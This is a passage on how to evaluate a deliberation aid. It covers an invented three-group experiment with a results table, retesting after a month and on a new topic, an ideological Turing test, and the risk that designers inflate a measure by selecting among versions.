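A borrowed reason may not last, so researchers need to test people again after the aid is gone. An invented experiment shows how much retesting can change the result. Researchers randomly divide people into three groups. One talks to the aid, another answers the same questions on paper, and the third spends the same time on something unrelated. At each test, the researchers ask everyone directly for reasons on both sides. The table gives the average number of reasons people gave for the opposite side.

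| | Before | With the aid or questions | A month later, alone | New topic, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Same questions on paper | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Unrelated task | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The number of opposing reasons nearly doubled while people were using the aid, but the questions on paper account for more than half of that rise. A designer who measured only the people with the aid, while they were using it, would credit the aid with all of it. People with the aid gave 0.8 more opposing reasons than people with the paper questions at first, and 0.4 more a month later. On the new topic, the two groups did equally well, and both did slightly better than people who did the unrelated task. People seem to have learned some lasting facts about the original issue from the aid, while any general habit of looking for objections came from the questions.

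Testing after a delay and testing on a new topic measure different things, so a study may need both. If Mara still mentions disabled drivers after a month, she has at least remembered them. If the council then proposes a new stadium and she also asks who would lose out, she has picked up a way of thinking. A new topic is a demanding test, though, because people's complexity scores vary a good deal between topics even without an intervention, and Mara may know nothing about stadiums.

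People can also forget a reason that changed their mind. Mara might change her mind about a daily closure because of the disabled drivers, and a month later remember only that she prefers weekends. Her count of reasons would have fallen back, even though the reason had a lasting effect. The later test should therefore include her ranking of the policies and her confidence as well as her reasons.

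None of this shows whether people understand the objections they list. To test that, researchers can ask people who hold the opposing view. Shopkeepers and disabled drivers could judge from what Mara writes whether she has stated their concerns fairly, as in the ideological Turing test. A coder gives a point for "Deliveries would take longer", but a café owner whose milk has to arrive before seven might find it too vague to recognise as their own concern. Mara has to write without the chatbot, because otherwise the judges may be assessing its understanding instead of hers.

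Designers can inflate a score as well as users can. If a company tries twenty versions of an aid and keeps the one whose users get the highest argument repertoire, it may well end up with the version that supplies the most objections, even if nobody intended that. Flechtner warns that making a measure a condition for deployment can change what people regard as good deliberation, and includes the Deliberative Reason Index in that warning. A company can reduce the risk by choosing a version with one measure and testing it with another. For example, it could choose by argument repertoire and then ask a new group of users, a month later, what would answer each objection they remember.
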